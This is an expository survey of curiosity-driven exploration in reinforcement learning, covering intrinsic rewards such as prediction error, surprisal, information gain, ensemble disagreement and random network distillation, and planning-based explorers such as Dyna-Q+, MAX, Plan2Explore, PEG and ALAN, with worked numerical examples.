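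Schmidhuber (2008) makes the broadest claim, arguing in *Driven by Compression Progress* that designers should build curiosity into an agent where external reward is rare, because an agent with limited computing power would take too long to discover that curiosity is useful. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. That is a large assumption, because an agent with a single easy task may never make up for the steps it uses to explore.

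Reward can come from the model because the model's errors show where there may be something to learn. Schmidhuber first rewarded those errors, on the optimistic assumption that a model improves wherever its error is high. He then considered two extreme cases. An agent that sits in the dark can soon predict everything it sees, and an agent in front of a screen of white noise can never predict what comes next. Both should be bored because neither model can improve, so he switched to rewarding the model's improvement instead of its errors.

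Burda and colleagues trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. These curious agents scored more points than a random agent in about three quarters of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, a longer rally leaves a less familiar pattern of bricks, so the agent is rewarded for keeping the ball in play. Burda and colleagues suspect that the results are partly due to game designers, who lay out games so that new sights and points tend to come together. In games where they don't, a curious agent can do worse than a random one.

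### A reward that any learner can use

After each real step, a curious agent usually computes an intrinsic reward from its model, adds any extrinsic reward, and passes the total to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which updates the policy as though the whole reward came from the environment.

A model used for reward only has to predict forward from states that the agent has visited. The agent never runs its policy inside the model, so the policy cannot learn from a long imagined rollout that has drifted from reality. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, lists the reinforcement learner as a separate component because it turns rewards into behaviour, whatever their source. His 1991 system used Q-learning, a model-free method. Later researchers used their rewards with whichever algorithm was current, without having to redesign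 it. Model-free learners also run easily in parallel, and Burda and colleagues typically collected data from 128 copies of an environment at once.

However, the policy still learns only from real steps. Unlike Dyna, this use of a model can make those steps more useful but does not add simulated ones.

### Prediction error, and where to measure it

Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Deep Predictive Models*, used prediction error almost as it stands. An encoder σ compresses each Atari screen, a small network M predicts the next compressed screen, and the error is

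e(s, a) = ‖σ(s′) − M(σ(s), a)‖²

The bonus is the model's prediction error, divided by the largest error so far to put it between 0 and 1, and then by t × C, where t is the number of steps taken and C is a constant. It therefore shrinks over time even if the model stops improving. In a version where the model predicted raw pixels, nearly every step earned the same bonus, which gave the agent no direction.

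Pixels have another drawback, which Pathak and colleagues illustrate with leaves moving in a breeze. No model will predict where each leaf goes, so an agent that draws reward from pixel error will watch the tree forever, although the leaves make no difference to anything it does. They wanted features that keep what the agent controls and what can affect it, and drop the rest. Their *Intrinsic Curiosity Module* (ICM) learns such features with an inverse model. An encoder φ turns each state into 288 numbers, and the inverse model has to work out from φ(s) and φ(s′) which action the agent took. The leaves don't help with that, so the encoder has no reason to represent them. A forward model then predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and a, and the intrinsic reward is its error:

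rⁱ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η sets the scale. The module trains both models on a weighted sum of the inverse and forward losses. The forward loss alone would not be enough, because an encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every state the same code. The inverse loss prevents this, because the action cannot be inferred from such a code.

Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include anything that can affect the agent, but training an inverse model does not guarantee this. For example, a car driven by someone else can hit the agent, but observing the car may not help the model infer which action the agent just took. Burda and colleagues also warn that these features may leave out important things the agent cannot immediately affect.

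Burda and colleagues compared four feature spaces, and none was clearly compact, informative and stable during training all at once. Pixels keep all the information, but agents that used them did badly in every environment. Inverse-dynamics features beat those of a random network in only 55% of the Atari games. Random features probably help because they never change, which gives the forward model a fixed target. On new levels of Super Mario Bros., learned features appeared to generalise better than random ones.

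### Surprisal and learning progress

Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, began with a definition of what the reward should measure. Call the environment's true probabilities P and the model's P_φ. The agent's surprise at a state and action is the KL divergence between them, which splits into two parts:

D_KL(P ‖ P_φ) = H(P, P_φ) − H(P)

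H(P, P_φ) is the average of −log P_φ(s′ | s, a) over next states drawn from the true dynamics P, and H(P) is the entropy of the next state, which measures its inherent randomness. The agent can't compute the divergence because it doesn't know P, so Achiam and Sastry offer two substitutes.

The first omits H(P) and rewards the *surprisal* of each outcome, −log P_φ(s′ | s, a). If the model predicts a Gaussian with fixed variance, surprisal equals the squared prediction error up to a scale factor and an additive constant, so the error rewards above are a special case.

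The second substitute is *k-step learning progress*. The agent keeps a copy of the model from k updates ago and rewards

log P_new(s′ | s, a) − log P_old(s′ | s, a)

which is positive when training has made the observed outcome look more likely. On average this is never more than the true divergence, and the gap closes as the new model approaches the truth.

The swinging door shows how surprisal and learning progress differ as rewards. Suppose the robot's model initially gives "open" a probability of 0.5, when the true probability is 0.6. The average surprisal is 0.693, of which 0.673 is the entropy of the door and only 0.020 is error the model could remove by learning. Once training brings the model's estimate to 0.6, learning progress is ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, when the door opens and ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.22, when it sticks. The average is 0.020, which equals the learnable part of the surprisal.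 From then on the learning-progress reward is zero, while the surprisal reward still averages 0.673, even though the model can learn nothing more about the door. This attraction to randomness is known as the noisy-TV problem.

Achiam and Sastry tested surprisal and learning progress as rewards on simulated control tasks with very sparse extrinsic reward, where the same learner without a bonus had a median score of zero. Surprisal did well on all the tasks, while one-step learning progress succeeded on two of the first four. On a third, in which a car must climb out of a valley, the model converged so quickly that the learning-progress reward fell to exactly zero before it had helped the agent. Achiam and Sastry argue that surprisal's tendency to reward noise matters little if the agent finds the extrinsic reward long before its model is fully trained. That defence depends on the task and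 doesn't apply to an agent with no extrinsic reward.

*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, a method that measures learning progress over whole regions of experience. In the Playground Experiment, a four-legged robot sat on a baby's play mat with a toy elephant to bite, a hanging toy to hit, and a second robot that imitated its sounds. One module predicted the effects of the robot's movements, and another tracked how fast those predictions were improving for each kind of activity. The reward was proportional to the fall in prediction error. The robot usually chose the activity with the steepest fall, but sometimes chose another so that it could notice new sources of progress. Its behaviour developed in stages, from disorganised movement to using the toys and exchanging sounds with the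 other robot, although nobody had programmed that order.

### Information gain

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, reward an agent for how much a transition changes its beliefs about the dynamics. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the model's parameters θ, and the intrinsic reward is the divergence between its new beliefs and its old ones:

rⁱ = D_KL[ p(θ | history, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | history) ]

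Suppose the robot has two equally likely theories about the right corridor: it leads to the dock either nine times in ten or once in ten. Whatever the outcome, one trip shifts the robot's beliefs from 50–50 to 90–10, an information gain of 0.37. After many trips down the left corridor, its remaining theories might be that the door there opens 59% or 61% of the time. Another trip barely shifts the odds, and the gain is below 0.001. The door is as random as before, but the robot no longer earns any noticeable reward for trying it.

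Computing these beliefs exactly is impossible for a neural network of useful size. VIME instead gives each weight in the network a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. After a transition, it takes one optimisation step towards the beliefs that this transition would justify. If a weight's mean moves from μ′ to μ and its standard deviation from σ′ to σ, the divergence is

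½ [ (σ/σ′)² + 2 ln(σ′/σ) + (μ − μ′)²/σ′² − 1 ]

and the agent adds this up over all the weights. A weight contributes a lot when its mean moves far relative to its old uncertainty, or when that uncertainty shrinks. *VIME* divides the total by a typical value from recent trajectories. *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018) applies much the same reward to a model that predicts in a latent state.

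VIME's drawback is computing time, since it needs a separate backward pass through the network for every transition. Achiam and Sastry timed 15 training iterations at 6 minutes 21 seconds with VIME, 3 minutes 23 seconds with surprisal and 1 minute 51 seconds with no bonus. On the hardest task, where an agent had to learn to swim and then collect pellets, surprisal and VIME ended with about the same median score, though surprisal's results varied more.

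### Disagreement within an ensemble

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, use the variance D(s, a) from the example of the robot's five models as the reward. They took the idea from active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to have labelled by finding those on which a committee of models disagrees. Their ensemble also has five members, and each predicts in a feature space.

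Because the agent can compute the disagreement D before it acts, it can differentiate D with respect to the action and adjust its policy to increase D, much as in supervised learning. The other rewards so far depend on how the environment responds, which the agent can't differentiate. Pathak and colleagues used this method on a real robot arm, which learned to interact with objects without any task reward. They kept to short horizons. To look further ahead, the agent would have to feed the models' predictions back into them, which would make curiosity a kind of planning.

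An ensemble also needs more parameters than a single model. In the experiments of *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the disagreement agent's ensemble had 26.47 million parameters, while the ICM agent's single dynamics model had 2.65 million.

### BYOL-Explore and its single loss

Most agents that draw reward from a learned model use one objective to learn features and another to compute intrinsic reward. *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor et al., 2022) uses the same prediction loss for both.

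An encoder compresses each observation into a code, and a recurrent network summarises the history so far. A second recurrent network starts from that summary and predicts the codes of up to K future observations, one step at a time. It receives the actions taken but not the observations that followed. The targets come from a second encoder whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's. The loss is the squared distance between prediction and target after scaling both to length 1, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles.

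In BYOL-Explore, the intrinsic reward for reaching an observation is the sum of the losses of all earlier predictions of it. If the model predicts up to K = 3 steps ahead, the reward for the observation at step 10 adds the errors of the predictions made at steps 7, 8 and 9. BYOL-Explore therefore rolls its model forward, but only along actions that the agent took. In the Atari experiments K was 8, though predicting a single step ahead worked slightly better there.

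It isn't obvious why the encoders don't give every observation the same code. Guo and colleagues' intuition is that the slow encoder is random at first, and the fast encoder has to capture something about the future to predict its output. The slow encoder gradually takes on what the fast encoder has learned and provides better targets. When Guo and colleagues froze the slow encoder at its random starting point, performance on the Atari games dropped sharply. This seems to conflict with Burda and colleagues' good results from random features, but the two teams used different games, algorithms and rewards.

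### Random network distillation, a boundary case

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, keep the prediction error and drop the dynamics. They create a target network f with random weights and never train it. A second network f̂ learns to reproduce f's output on the observations the agent meets, and the reward for observation x is

rⁱ = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

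The target's output has no meaning in itself and only gives f̂ something fixed to predict. f̂ predicts it well on observations like those it has trained on and badly on others. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, the prediction error on a rare digit fell steadily as the researchers added examples of it to the training data.

Burda and colleagues trace prediction error to four causes: too little data, random outcomes, a model that lacks the capacity or information to predict correctly, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the first is a reason to explore. Random network distillation (RND) removes the second and third causes because its target is a fixed function that the predictor f̂ can represent. It also takes little compute, requiring one pass through a network per batch of observations.

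Neither network in random network distillation (RND) models actions or their consequences, so a planner could not use them. RND also rewards different behavior. Suppose a robot has often visited both a dock and a store room but has never tried the hatch between them. A dynamics model may predict badly what happens when the robot goes through the hatch, and an agent rewarded for that error would try it. RND gives almost no reward for doing so, because both rooms look familiar. It measures how new an observation is, which is only part of what there is to learn about an environment.

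*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces the fixed target output with a sample from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent and its decline easier to analyse. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which may not hold for similar states.

The rewards differ in what they require and in what they pay once the model has learned all it can:

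| Intrinsic reward | Based on | Needs the observed next state? | Reward that remains after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, ICM | Distance between prediction and outcome | Yes | Positive wherever randomness shows in the features |
| Surprisal | −log of the outcome's predicted probability | Yes | The entropy of the outcome |
| k-step learning progress | Change in that log-probability after training | Yes | About zero |
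| Information gain (VIME) | Change in beliefs about the model's weights | Yes | About zero |
| Ensemble disagreement | Variance of several predictions | No | About zero |
| BYOL-Explore | Summed errors of earlier latent predictions | Yes | Positive wherever randomness shows in the latent code |
| RND | Error in copying a fixed random network | Yes, but not the state or action before it | About zero |

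### Adding curiosity to a task

When there is a task, the agent usually maximises a weighted sum:

r = r_extrinsic + β × r_intrinsic

The weight β decides how much task reward the agent will give up to explore. For the robot at the junction, going left was worth 0.94 and going right 0.76. Suppose the robot adds to its reward β times the ensemble disagreement, which was 0.004 on the left and 0.06 on the right, and that the step back from the store room earns nothing. Counting the bonuses along the way, the right corridor becomes the better choice once β exceeds about 3. With β = 1 the robot never tries the right corridor, while with β = 5 it goes right until disagreement there has fallen to about 0.037 and then returns to the left corridor.

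There is no known formula for β, and the right value depends on the scale of both rewards. Guo and colleagues used 0.1 on Atari after normalising both. Achiam and Sastry reduce the weight automatically whenever the average bonus in a batch exceeds 1. In environments where the agent can die, bonuses that are negative on average encourage it to end the episode early, because each extra step tends to lower its total reward. Achiam and Sastry therefore shift the bonuses until the average is at least zero.

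Telling a curious agent when a game is over can leak information about the task, because in many games rewarding survival alone produces a good score. Burda and colleagues therefore removed the signal in their experiments without task reward, so death became an ordinary transition back to the start of the game. The agent still learned to avoid dying, because it could already predict the start well and earned little curiosity reward there.

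The value of extrinsic reward should not carry over past the end of a game, because an agent could then collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat. RND therefore learns separate value functions for extrinsic reward (V_E) and intrinsic reward (V_I) and adds them, which works because the return of a sum of rewards is the sum of their returns. V_E stops at the end of a game while V_I continues, and each can have its own discount factor. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, letting intrinsic value carry over helped the agent find more rooms, but the average score was similar.

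The intrinsic part also changes during training, unlike a normal reward. The robot's bonus for the right corridor falls as the models learn, so a value function that has just assigned the corridor a high value is soon out of date. This is inherent in the method, because anything new becomes familiar. If the features are still training, the error can also change where the agent has learned nothing about the dynamics, but this is avoidable. Stadie and colleagues noted that the bonus changes the learning problem over time but did not find this a major obstacle.

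Most later systems divide the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation, which keeps its scale steady and makes β easier to set. This normalisation also keeps the bonus from fading as the model improves, because the normalised rewards hardly change even if errors everywhere fall to a tenth of their former size. The agent still prefers unfamiliar places to familiar ones, but the bonus stays about as strong relative to the task reward as before. Stadie and colleagues instead divide the bonus by time, which ends exploration on schedule whether or not there is anything left to find.

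### Paying for what the model predicts well

Nothing forces a designer to reward the model's failures. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reward the agent for reaching states that are likely given what it has already seen:

r = log p_θ(s)

Here p_θ is a density model of the states visited so far in the episode, so, like RND, it models states and not dynamics. In Tetris, suppose the density model treats each square of the board separately, and one square has been empty 95% of the time. The reward for that square is ln 0.95, or about −0.05, when it is empty and ln 0.05, or about −3.0, when it is full. Summed over the board, the reward is highest when the agent clears rows and keeps the board low, which is also good Tetris play.

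The reward changes after every step, as a curiosity bonus does, so the usual convergence arguments do not directly apply. Berseth and colleagues restore them by giving the policy the parameters of p_θ and the step count as extra inputs, which makes the reward a fixed function of the policy's inputs.

Rewarding an agent for avoiding surprise makes sense only in some environments. In a stable one, where little happens unless the agent acts, the agent can earn a high reward by standing still, so rewarding curiosity works better. In an unstable one, where new things happen constantly, a curious agent can earn reward just by watching, while an agent that minimises surprise has to learn to keep order. Berseth and colleagues imagine a robot in changeable weather that builds a shelter, which is surprising at first but makes everything afterwards more predictable. Without any task reward, their agents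 learned to play Tetris, to survive in Doom and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling off a cliff.

The model's reward can also be added to a task's own reward. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) did this for energy management in simulation, with a tuned weight of about 0.12, and energy use became steadier.

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, reward predictability under a model of someone else's behaviour. Their method, VIPER, first trains a video model on recordings of experts performing a task. The model predicts each frame from the frames before it and receives no actions, so it forecasts what an expert's video would show next, whatever the agent does. The researchers then freeze it and reward the agent with

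r = ln p(next frame | earlier frames) + β × r_exploration

The first term is high when the agent's video looks like an expert's. It scores a given video the same way throughout training because the video model no longer learns.

Escontrela and colleagues derive the second term, an exploration bonus, from the goal of matching the whole range of expert behaviour. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, which practically never happens. Similarly, an agent that only maximised likelihood would seek the single most likely video, even if the expert would almost never produce it. To match the expert's range, the agent must also keep its own behaviour varied, and the bonus approximates a reward for that variety. The researchers used RND as the bonus for a model-free learner and ensemble disagreement for a Dreamer agent. The total reward therefore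 favours behaviour that the expert's model predicts well and situations where the agent has little experience.

VIPER reached nearly expert level on 15 simulated control tasks. On six robot-arm tasks it beat an agent trained on the true reward, which came only after long sequences of correct actions, whereas VIPER gives a reward at every step. But likelihood was sometimes a misleading reward. The experts in the Pong recordings never conceded a point, so once the opponent scored, the video model assigned a low likelihood to the scoreboard and the agent began to play erratically. Masking the scoreboard helped. On the robot arm, neighbouring frames were so similar that standing still was highly likely, and the agent rarely moved until the researchers trained the video model on every fourth frame.

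VIPER trains its agents without a task reward, but its expert videos came from agents trained on the true reward or from a motion planner with full knowledge of the scene. Unlike curiosity, this method requires that the task has already been solved.

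## The case for planning toward what the model cannot yet predict

A curious agent usually finds out how novel a step was only after taking it. Suppose the robot goes through the hatch between the dock and the store room for the first time, and its model badly mispredicts what happens. The reward for that error raises the value of the hatch, so the robot keeps going back through it, although the model learned most of what it could on the first pass. The robot stops only when the shrinking reward has brought the value back down.

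Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, call this over-commitment and call agents that explore this way *reactive*. They prefer an *active* agent, which uses its dynamics model to predict which actions will lead somewhere informative and then takes them. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, make the same distinction between *retrospective* novelty, which the agent measures after reaching a state, and *expected* novelty, which it estimates beforehand. Both teams want the agent to plan, as in Dyna or Dreamer, but with an intrinsic reward instead of the task reward.

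### Dyna-Q+

An early agent that did both was Dyna-Q+, the version of Dyna in which Sutton added a bonus for actions left untried for a long time. Mahmood (2020), in *Planning, Learning and Acting*, gives the details. When the agent simulates a transition, it replaces the reward r with

r + κ√τ(s, a)

where τ(s, a) is the number of steps since it last tried action a in state s, and κ is a small constant. Real transitions keep their real reward. The agent may also simulate actions it has never tried, provided it has visited the state.

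With κ = 0.01, going left at the junction is worth 0.94 to the robot and going right is worth 0.76. The detour to the right has two steps, in and back, and the robot has tried neither for τ steps. The planner adds a bonus of 0.01√τ for the first step and 0.9 × 0.01√τ for the second. Ignoring the small bonus on the left, these bonuses close the gap of 0.18 after about 88 steps, and the robot tries the right corridor again.

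If the robot added the bonus only when choosing its next action, it would count the bonus for the first step alone and wait about 317 steps. The difference grows with distance, because a bonus left out of planning cannot draw the agent towards anything several steps away. Weatherwax (2005) tried this variant, which comes from a textbook exercise, on a maze in which a shortcut opens partway through. The variant never found the shortcut, but Dyna-Q+ did. IntroRL's *Chapter 8 Planning & Learning* covers a companion test, in which the short route closes and a longer one opens. Dyna-Q+ beat plain Dyna on both mazes, before and after the change.

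The weakness of Dyna-Q+ is that its bonus depends on how long ago the robot last tried an action. This makes sense in a building where doors open and close, since old records become less reliable, but in a building that never changes the robot will keep rechecking the store room forever. Dayan and Sejnowski's *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control* gives the idea a firmer basis by deriving exploratory behaviour from a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty. The method is approximate because the exact balance between exploring and collecting reward is intractable in general.

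### Adding up information in advance

Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, dropped the task reward and asked how an agent should act to learn as much as possible about its environment. Their measure is information gain, the same quantity that VIME later used as a reward. VIME computes it after each transition. Sun and colleagues average it over the outcomes the agent considers possible, so the agent knows the expected gain g before it acts. The value of taking action a after history h, with n steps left, is then

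qₙ(h, a) = g(a | h) + E[ maxₐ′ qₙ₋₁(h′, a′) ]

where h′ is the history after the action and its outcome. An action can be worth taking because it is informative or because it leads to a place where later actions will be.

Sun and colleagues conclude that information gains add up like ordinary rewards only when the agent is planning ahead. Suppose again that the robot has two equally likely theories, that the right corridor leads to the dock nine times in ten or that it does so once in ten. The first trip has an expected information gain of 0.368 and the second 0.146, and the expected gain from both trips together is exactly their sum, 0.514. Now suppose the robot makes the trips, and the first reaches the dock but the second doesn't. The robot is back at 50–50. Yet the first trip moved its beliefs by 0.37 and the second moved them back by 0.51, so an agent that collects these gains as rewards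 receives a total of 0.88 even though its beliefs are the same as when it started.

The exact plan takes too long to compute, because the work grows exponentially with the number of steps. A shortcut is to plan as though the agent's beliefs will stay fixed, take one step, update the beliefs and plan again. The error this causes provably shrinks with the inverse square of the smallest count in the agent's records, and it becomes negligible in any finite environment where every state can be reached from every other.

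The test of the shortcut used 60 states: two clusters of five, with random transitions inside each, joined by a corridor of 50 states with deterministic transitions. A model-free Q-learning agent, with information gain as its reward, never left the first cluster. Within a few attempts it learned all there was to know about the corridor's first steps, so entering the corridor soon appeared to have no value, and nothing in its experience indicated that a second cluster existed. The planning agent moved back and forth between the clusters and gathered information fastest, especially early on. In this test, planning further ahead mainly sped up information gathering, since an agent that looked only one step ahead also crossed the corridor.

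### Total uncertainty minus randomness

Sun and colleagues could compute information gain exactly because their environment was small and tabular. For neural networks, an ensemble can provide a good estimate, which shows why it makes sense to plan for disagreement among the ensemble's members.

Let w stand for the right model of the environment, which the agent doesn't know. The expected information gain is how much the next state s′ would tell the agent about w. This quantity, the *mutual information*, is symmetric, so it is also how much knowing w would tell the agent about s′. That is easier to write down, as the agent's present uncertainty about s′ minus the uncertainty it would still have if it knew the right model:

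I(s′; w | s, a) = H(s′ | s, a) − H(s′ | w, s, a)

H is entropy. The first term is the total uncertainty, the second is the aleatoric part, and their difference is the epistemic part. With an ensemble, the first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction and the second is the average of the members' entropies.

The robot's five models gave the left corridor an average probability of 0.6 of leading to the dock. That average has an entropy of 0.673, and the models' own entropies average 0.665, so the expected information gain is 0.008. For the right corridor, two models predicted 0.5 and three predicted 0. Their average of 0.2 has an entropy of 0.500, but their own entropies average only 0.277, so the expected gain is 0.223. An agent that subtracts the randomness from total uncertainty therefore goes right, even though total uncertainty is higher on the left.

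Sekar and colleagues simplify this further. Each network in their ensemble predicts a bell curve with a learned mean and a fixed variance, so the second term is the same for every state and action, and the agent only has to maximise the first. The entropy of several overlapping bell curves has no exact formula, but it rises as their centres move apart, so they use the variance of the predicted means instead. This variance is the ensemble disagreement D.

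The fixed variance matters when some parts of the environment are noisier than others. For a single-number prediction, the information gain is at most ½ ln(1 + D/σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. If D is 0.04, that limit is 0.80 where σ² = 0.01 but 0.02 where σ² = 1. A planner that uses D alone rates the two places equally, although it would learn far less from the noisy one. Sekar and colleagues reply that D still measures what the agent can learn about the average outcome. Shyam and colleagues let their networks predict the variance, but found that an agent in a nearly deterministic environment could waste effort on matching tiny variances. In all their continuous experiments, they reduced the sensitivity to variance to a tenth, which makes their method close to one with a fixed variance.

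### MAX

The MAX agent plans in a copy of the environment built from the ensemble. The copy has the same states and actions, but a randomly chosen ensemble member supplies each transition, and the reward is the expected information gain. MAX trains a policy in this copy, starting from its current state, then follows that policy in the real environment, retrains the ensemble on the resulting data and repeats.

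Shyam and colleagues first tested MAX on a row of 50 states. The effects of "left" and "right" were swapped in about half of them, so an agent could not cross the row by always choosing "right". MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes, while two reactive agents had tried 40% of them after 60. The comparison favors MAX because the reactive agents were built to collect reward as they explored, and MAX ignored reward.

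The tests on simulated robots are fairer, because they include an agent that is rewarded for the same kind of disagreement but trains its policy only on real transitions. MAX got a four-legged "ant" robot to the far end of a U-shaped maze within 40 episodes, or 12,000 steps, when the reactive agents were about halfway. On the half-cheetah, each method first collected data without a task, and the researchers then trained policies for running and flipping inside the resulting models. Planned exploration gave better policies overall. Random data was enough to learn running, so only flipping really tested the exploration. An agent rewarded for prediction error did poorly because the researchers had added noise to the dynamics.

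### Plan2Explore's two algorithms

MAX worked with a robot's joint positions and velocities. Plan2Explore, the agent of Sekar and colleagues, does much the same from camera images by building on Dreamer. Its exploration algorithm starts with a few episodes of random actions and then repeats four steps:

1. It trains a world model on every episode recorded so far.
2. It trains five small networks. Each takes the model's latent state and an action, and predicts the 1,024 features that the image encoder will extract from the next image.
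3. It trains an exploration policy inside the world model, with Dreamer's procedure for learning from imagined rollouts. The reward at each imagined step is the variance among the five predictions.
4. It runs the policy in the real environment and adds the new episode to the records.

The second algorithm begins when somebody supplies a task in the form of a reward function:

1. It applies the reward function to the recorded episodes and trains a reward predictor on the results.
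2. It trains a new policy in imagined rollouts, with the predicted task reward in place of the disagreement.
3. It runs the new policy. For zero-shot control it stops here. Otherwise it adds the new episodes to the records and repeats.

The exploration algorithm could not use prediction error directly in its third step, because an imagined rollout has no observed next state. The model's own prediction is the only next state available, so the error would be zero everywhere. Disagreement requires only a state and an action, so the agent can compute it for imagined states too. A planner can use prediction error only indirectly, by having another network learn to predict the error from past experience. Sekar and colleagues did this to compare their agent fairly with one that uses prediction error.

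### The 2020 experiments

The Plan2Explore experiments covered 20 simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as swinging up a pendulum or making a hopper hop. The agents saw only 64-by-64-pixel images, and each experiment ran with three random seeds. The comparison agent that received the task reward throughout was the first version of Dreamer.

In the zero-shot test, the agents explored for 3.5 million steps without any reward. In the adaptation test, on eight of the tasks, they explored for 1,000 episodes without reward and then collected up to 150 more with the task reward. Dreamer received the task reward in all 1,150 episodes. The highest possible score on a task is 1,000.

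| Agent | Zero-shot average, 20 tasks | Average after adaptation, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, with reward throughout | 695 | 700 |
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 644 |
| Prediction error, planned through a forecast | 489 | 538 |
| Disagreement, seen in retrospect | Tested on 8 tasks only | 259 |
| Random actions | 342 | 155 |

Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's average score zero-shot, without reward, and 92% after adaptation. Its zero-shot policy beat Dreamer at making the hopper hop (433 to 337) and came close on the pendulum, but it scored 183 against 921 on walking with a four-legged robot. Sekar and colleagues describe the zero-shot result as almost matching Dreamer, which is true of some tasks but generous as a summary.

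The comparison with the retrospective agent is the best test of planning. That agent uses the same disagreement reward as Plan2Explore but cannot plan to visit states more than one step from those already recorded. Plan2Explore scored higher on all eight tasks where both agents ran zero-shot, averaging 637 against 227. On the pendulum, it scored 793 against 1. The choice between disagreement and prediction error mattered much less once the agent could plan for either. Plan2Explore did better than the prediction-error agent on 12 of the 20 tasks and worse on the other eight, which is a modest advantage with three seeds.

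Sekar and colleagues also tested whether exploration gives a more reusable model than practising one task. They trained a Dreamer agent to make the cheetah run forward, then used its data to learn to run backward, flip forward and flip backward. The resulting agent did about as well on these tasks as one trained on random data, while Plan2Explore's data was enough to learn all three. This is expected, since an agent rewarded for running forward has little reason to find out what happens when it flips.

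### Planning a goal: PEG

Plan2Explore's policy looks only as far ahead as its imagined rollouts and critic allow. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) extends this horizon by splitting each episode in two. The agent uses its planner only to choose a goal, which a policy trained to reach goals pursues in the first half. In the second half, a Plan2Explore policy explores from wherever the first one ended up.

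PEG draws a batch of candidate goals and rolls out the goal-reaching policy in the world model for each one. It scores each goal by the *exploration value* of the last imagined state, which is the disagreement reward the second policy can expect to collect from there. It then refines the candidates with MPPI, the planner that TD-MPC2 also uses, and sends the agent to the best one. One imagined rollout per goal was enough. Searching over goals is also easier than searching over long sequences of actions, because the size of a goal doesn't grow with the length of the task.

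PEG scores each goal by where the agent would end up if it pursued that goal. Earlier methods sent the agent to rarely visited states, which may be out of its reach or may be dead ends. Hu and colleagues ran ten seeds in each of four environments. Halfway through training in a simulated ant maze, PEG's agent had recorded about 68,000 visits to the farthest part of the maze, compared with about 3,000 for the closest competitor. In the hardest environment, where a robot arm stacked three blocks, PEG succeeded about 30% of the time while every other method stayed near zero. Those methods included Plan2Explore and LEXA, which alternates between a Plan2Explore policy and goals drawn at random from its records. LEXA did worse than Plan2Explore alone, so setting goals helps only if the agent sets good ones. When the researchers removed the second half of the episode, PEG's success in the ant maze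 fell to zero.

### ALAN in two play kitchens

All of these experiments ran in simulation, where steps are easy to collect. *ALAN* (Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak, 2023) used a real robot arm, which explored six objects in two toy kitchens: a cabinet, a knife, a hanging pan, a shelf, a fridge and a pot. The robot had 100 to 150 attempts at each object, with 20 steps per attempt.

In ALAN's experiments, the comparison method, LEXA, sought disagreement over the whole camera image. The arm takes up much of that image, so LEXA spent its attempts improving its predictions of the arm instead of exploring objects. ALAN masks the arm out of each image and marks the pixels that have changed since the attempt began. Its world model learns to predict this change, and an ensemble learns to predict how the change develops. The planner then uses the cross-entropy method to search for actions that should move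 something and on whose effects the ensemble disagrees. Both methods also used an object detector to place the gripper near an object before each attempt, so that the robot didn't spend its time moving through empty space.

In the test, the researchers gave the robot a photograph of a goal, such as an open fridge. The robot found the recorded attempt that had come closest to it, refined those actions with the planner and carried them out. In ten trials per task, ALAN opened the cabinet ten times, the shelf eight times and the fridge seven times, and picked up the knife six times. LEXA opened the cabinet twice and failed at the other three tasks. A version of ALAN that sought change but not disagreement opened the cabinet seven times, the shelf nine times and the fridge five times, and never picked up the knife.

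Much of ALAN's advantage came from rewarding the robot for moving objects, an objective chosen by its designers rather than derived from the model. Disagreement was decisive on the task that needed the most precise control. Because the robot started from recorded attempts, the scores mainly measure whether exploration had found the behaviour, and they are weak evidence that the model could have planned it from scratch. People also had to step in whenever the knife or the pan fell.

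### Steering by a model towards its own gaps

The obvious objection to all these systems is that the planner seeks out the states its model predicts worst, yet relies on that same model to reach them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) raise this objection in *Planning with Exploration* about the start of training, when the model is wrong almost everywhere. Its uncertainty estimates are then wrong too, so a bonus based on them misleads the agent.

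They still want the bonus because, in four control tasks, model-based agents stopped improving after about 400,000 steps while model-free agents kept improving and overtook them. They think this happened because the model was trained on too narrow a range of states to predict rewards elsewhere. They therefore keep the bonus's weight β at zero for an initial period, then raise it linearly to a cap as the model improves. This suits an agent that already gets some task reward, but an agent with no reward could only act at random during the initial period. Their bonus is the entropy of the predicted next state, which includes the randomness that Sekar and colleagues subtract, so part of the trouble may come from the bonus itself rather than from planning for it.

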